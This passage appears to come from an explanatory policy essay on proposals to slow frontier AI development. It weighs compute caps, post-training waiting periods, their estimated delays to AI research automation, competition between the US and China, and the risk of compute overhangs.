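A compute cap limits research directly but is harder to audit. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every computing job, classify its purpose and submit the totals to an independent auditor. In their example, the share of compute spent on improving capabilities falls from 64% to 19%, and the share spent on serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Some work is hard to classify, because an experiment meant to make a model safer may also make it more capable. Leicht thinks companies could easily game such limits. Better algorithms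 would also let companies achieve more with the same 15% of their compute, so a fixed cap would slow progress less over time.

Evaluators inside a company can see things that public records don't show, as METR did at Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who discovers a broken promise but can't punish it depends on public pressure or the company's goodwill.

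### How much time would these proposals buy?

Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait than the one it recommends requiring by law. It has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve the capabilities of future models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed a training run.

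A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can continue to use the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. During the wait, researchers complete five-sixths of the work they could have done with it, so they lose about 2.3 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, they lose seven days. A 75-day wait would delay research by about 12 days in the first case and 37 in the second.

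Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with a more detailed model of AI progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

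These are middle estimates from wide ranges, and they assume the waits continue throughout a period of rapidly accelerating progress. The longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply even to small model improvements. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one pre-training run, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the modelled figure is probably slightly too low. Häggström considers Anthropic's 14 days far too little. Even if every wait stopped research completely, the total delay over six generations of models would be only 84 days.

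The compute cap should have a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, though they are not confident in the details of their proposal. Their estimate and Lifland's both come from a group that favours a much stronger slowdown, and both could be wrong if AI research accelerates more slowly than the group expects.

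Two months is much shorter than the adoption lags for most earlier technologies, and would not have been enough to finish the technical standards for the EU AI Act or run a school trial. A year could be more useful, though the year-long plateau after GPT-4 was too short for governments to put new rules into practice. How useful a short delay is therefore depends on whether specific work is ready to start, such as testing a new model or fixing flaws the model has found.

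Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. Now that researchers can study much more capable models, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period alone is unlikely to produce that long a delay.

### Would rivals slow down too?

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors, and a country may fear losing its lead. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers agree on shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Amodei notes that some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult, so governments would have to support them.

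Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States could slow its research without losing its lead. It is only a few months ahead in research, but it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. It could keep using that compute for AI services while running research below full speed. The AI Futures Project adds in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less advanced American models to copy or steal.

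This supports a modest slowdown more strongly than a long one. A compute advantage helps a country serve more users, but a rival with better algorithms could partly make up for having fewer chips. Lifland thinks developing superintelligence safely would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore wants an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

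Companies may have other motives for supporting a slowdown. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that it would help the leading AI companies deal with overhangs that rapid model progress has created. This does not make the proposal wrong, but the companies might abandon it once a slower pace no longer benefits them, which would be harder if the slowdown were required by law.

### What would happen to the benefits and the spare chips?

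Slowing the frontier could delay medical treatments as well as risks. Amodei acknowledges this, noting that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. The harm would depend on how the slowdown was designed. A data-centre moratorium would limit the compute available to hospitals and businesses that want to use existing models. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, these users might get more compute, which could speed up absorption while the frontier moved more slowly.

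But a compute cap could create a resource overhang. Suppose a company cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15% under the cap. If the cap ended overnight and the company went back to its old split, that research would have more than four times as much compute. Data centres built during the slowdown would add to the increase. Spaced releases could create a different kind of jump if developers kept improving their private models between public launches.

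AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several objections to a slowdown, including that faster progress now might be smoother, or might force later progress to be slower. The objection is strongest against a pause with a fixed end date, because companies could prepare to resume at full speed on that day. A regulator could reduce the overhang by raising the cap gradually, for example from 15% to 20% and then 25%, and could stop raising it if new problems appeared. Larsen and Dean would use the year gained to put a more durable agreement in place before the cap ended.
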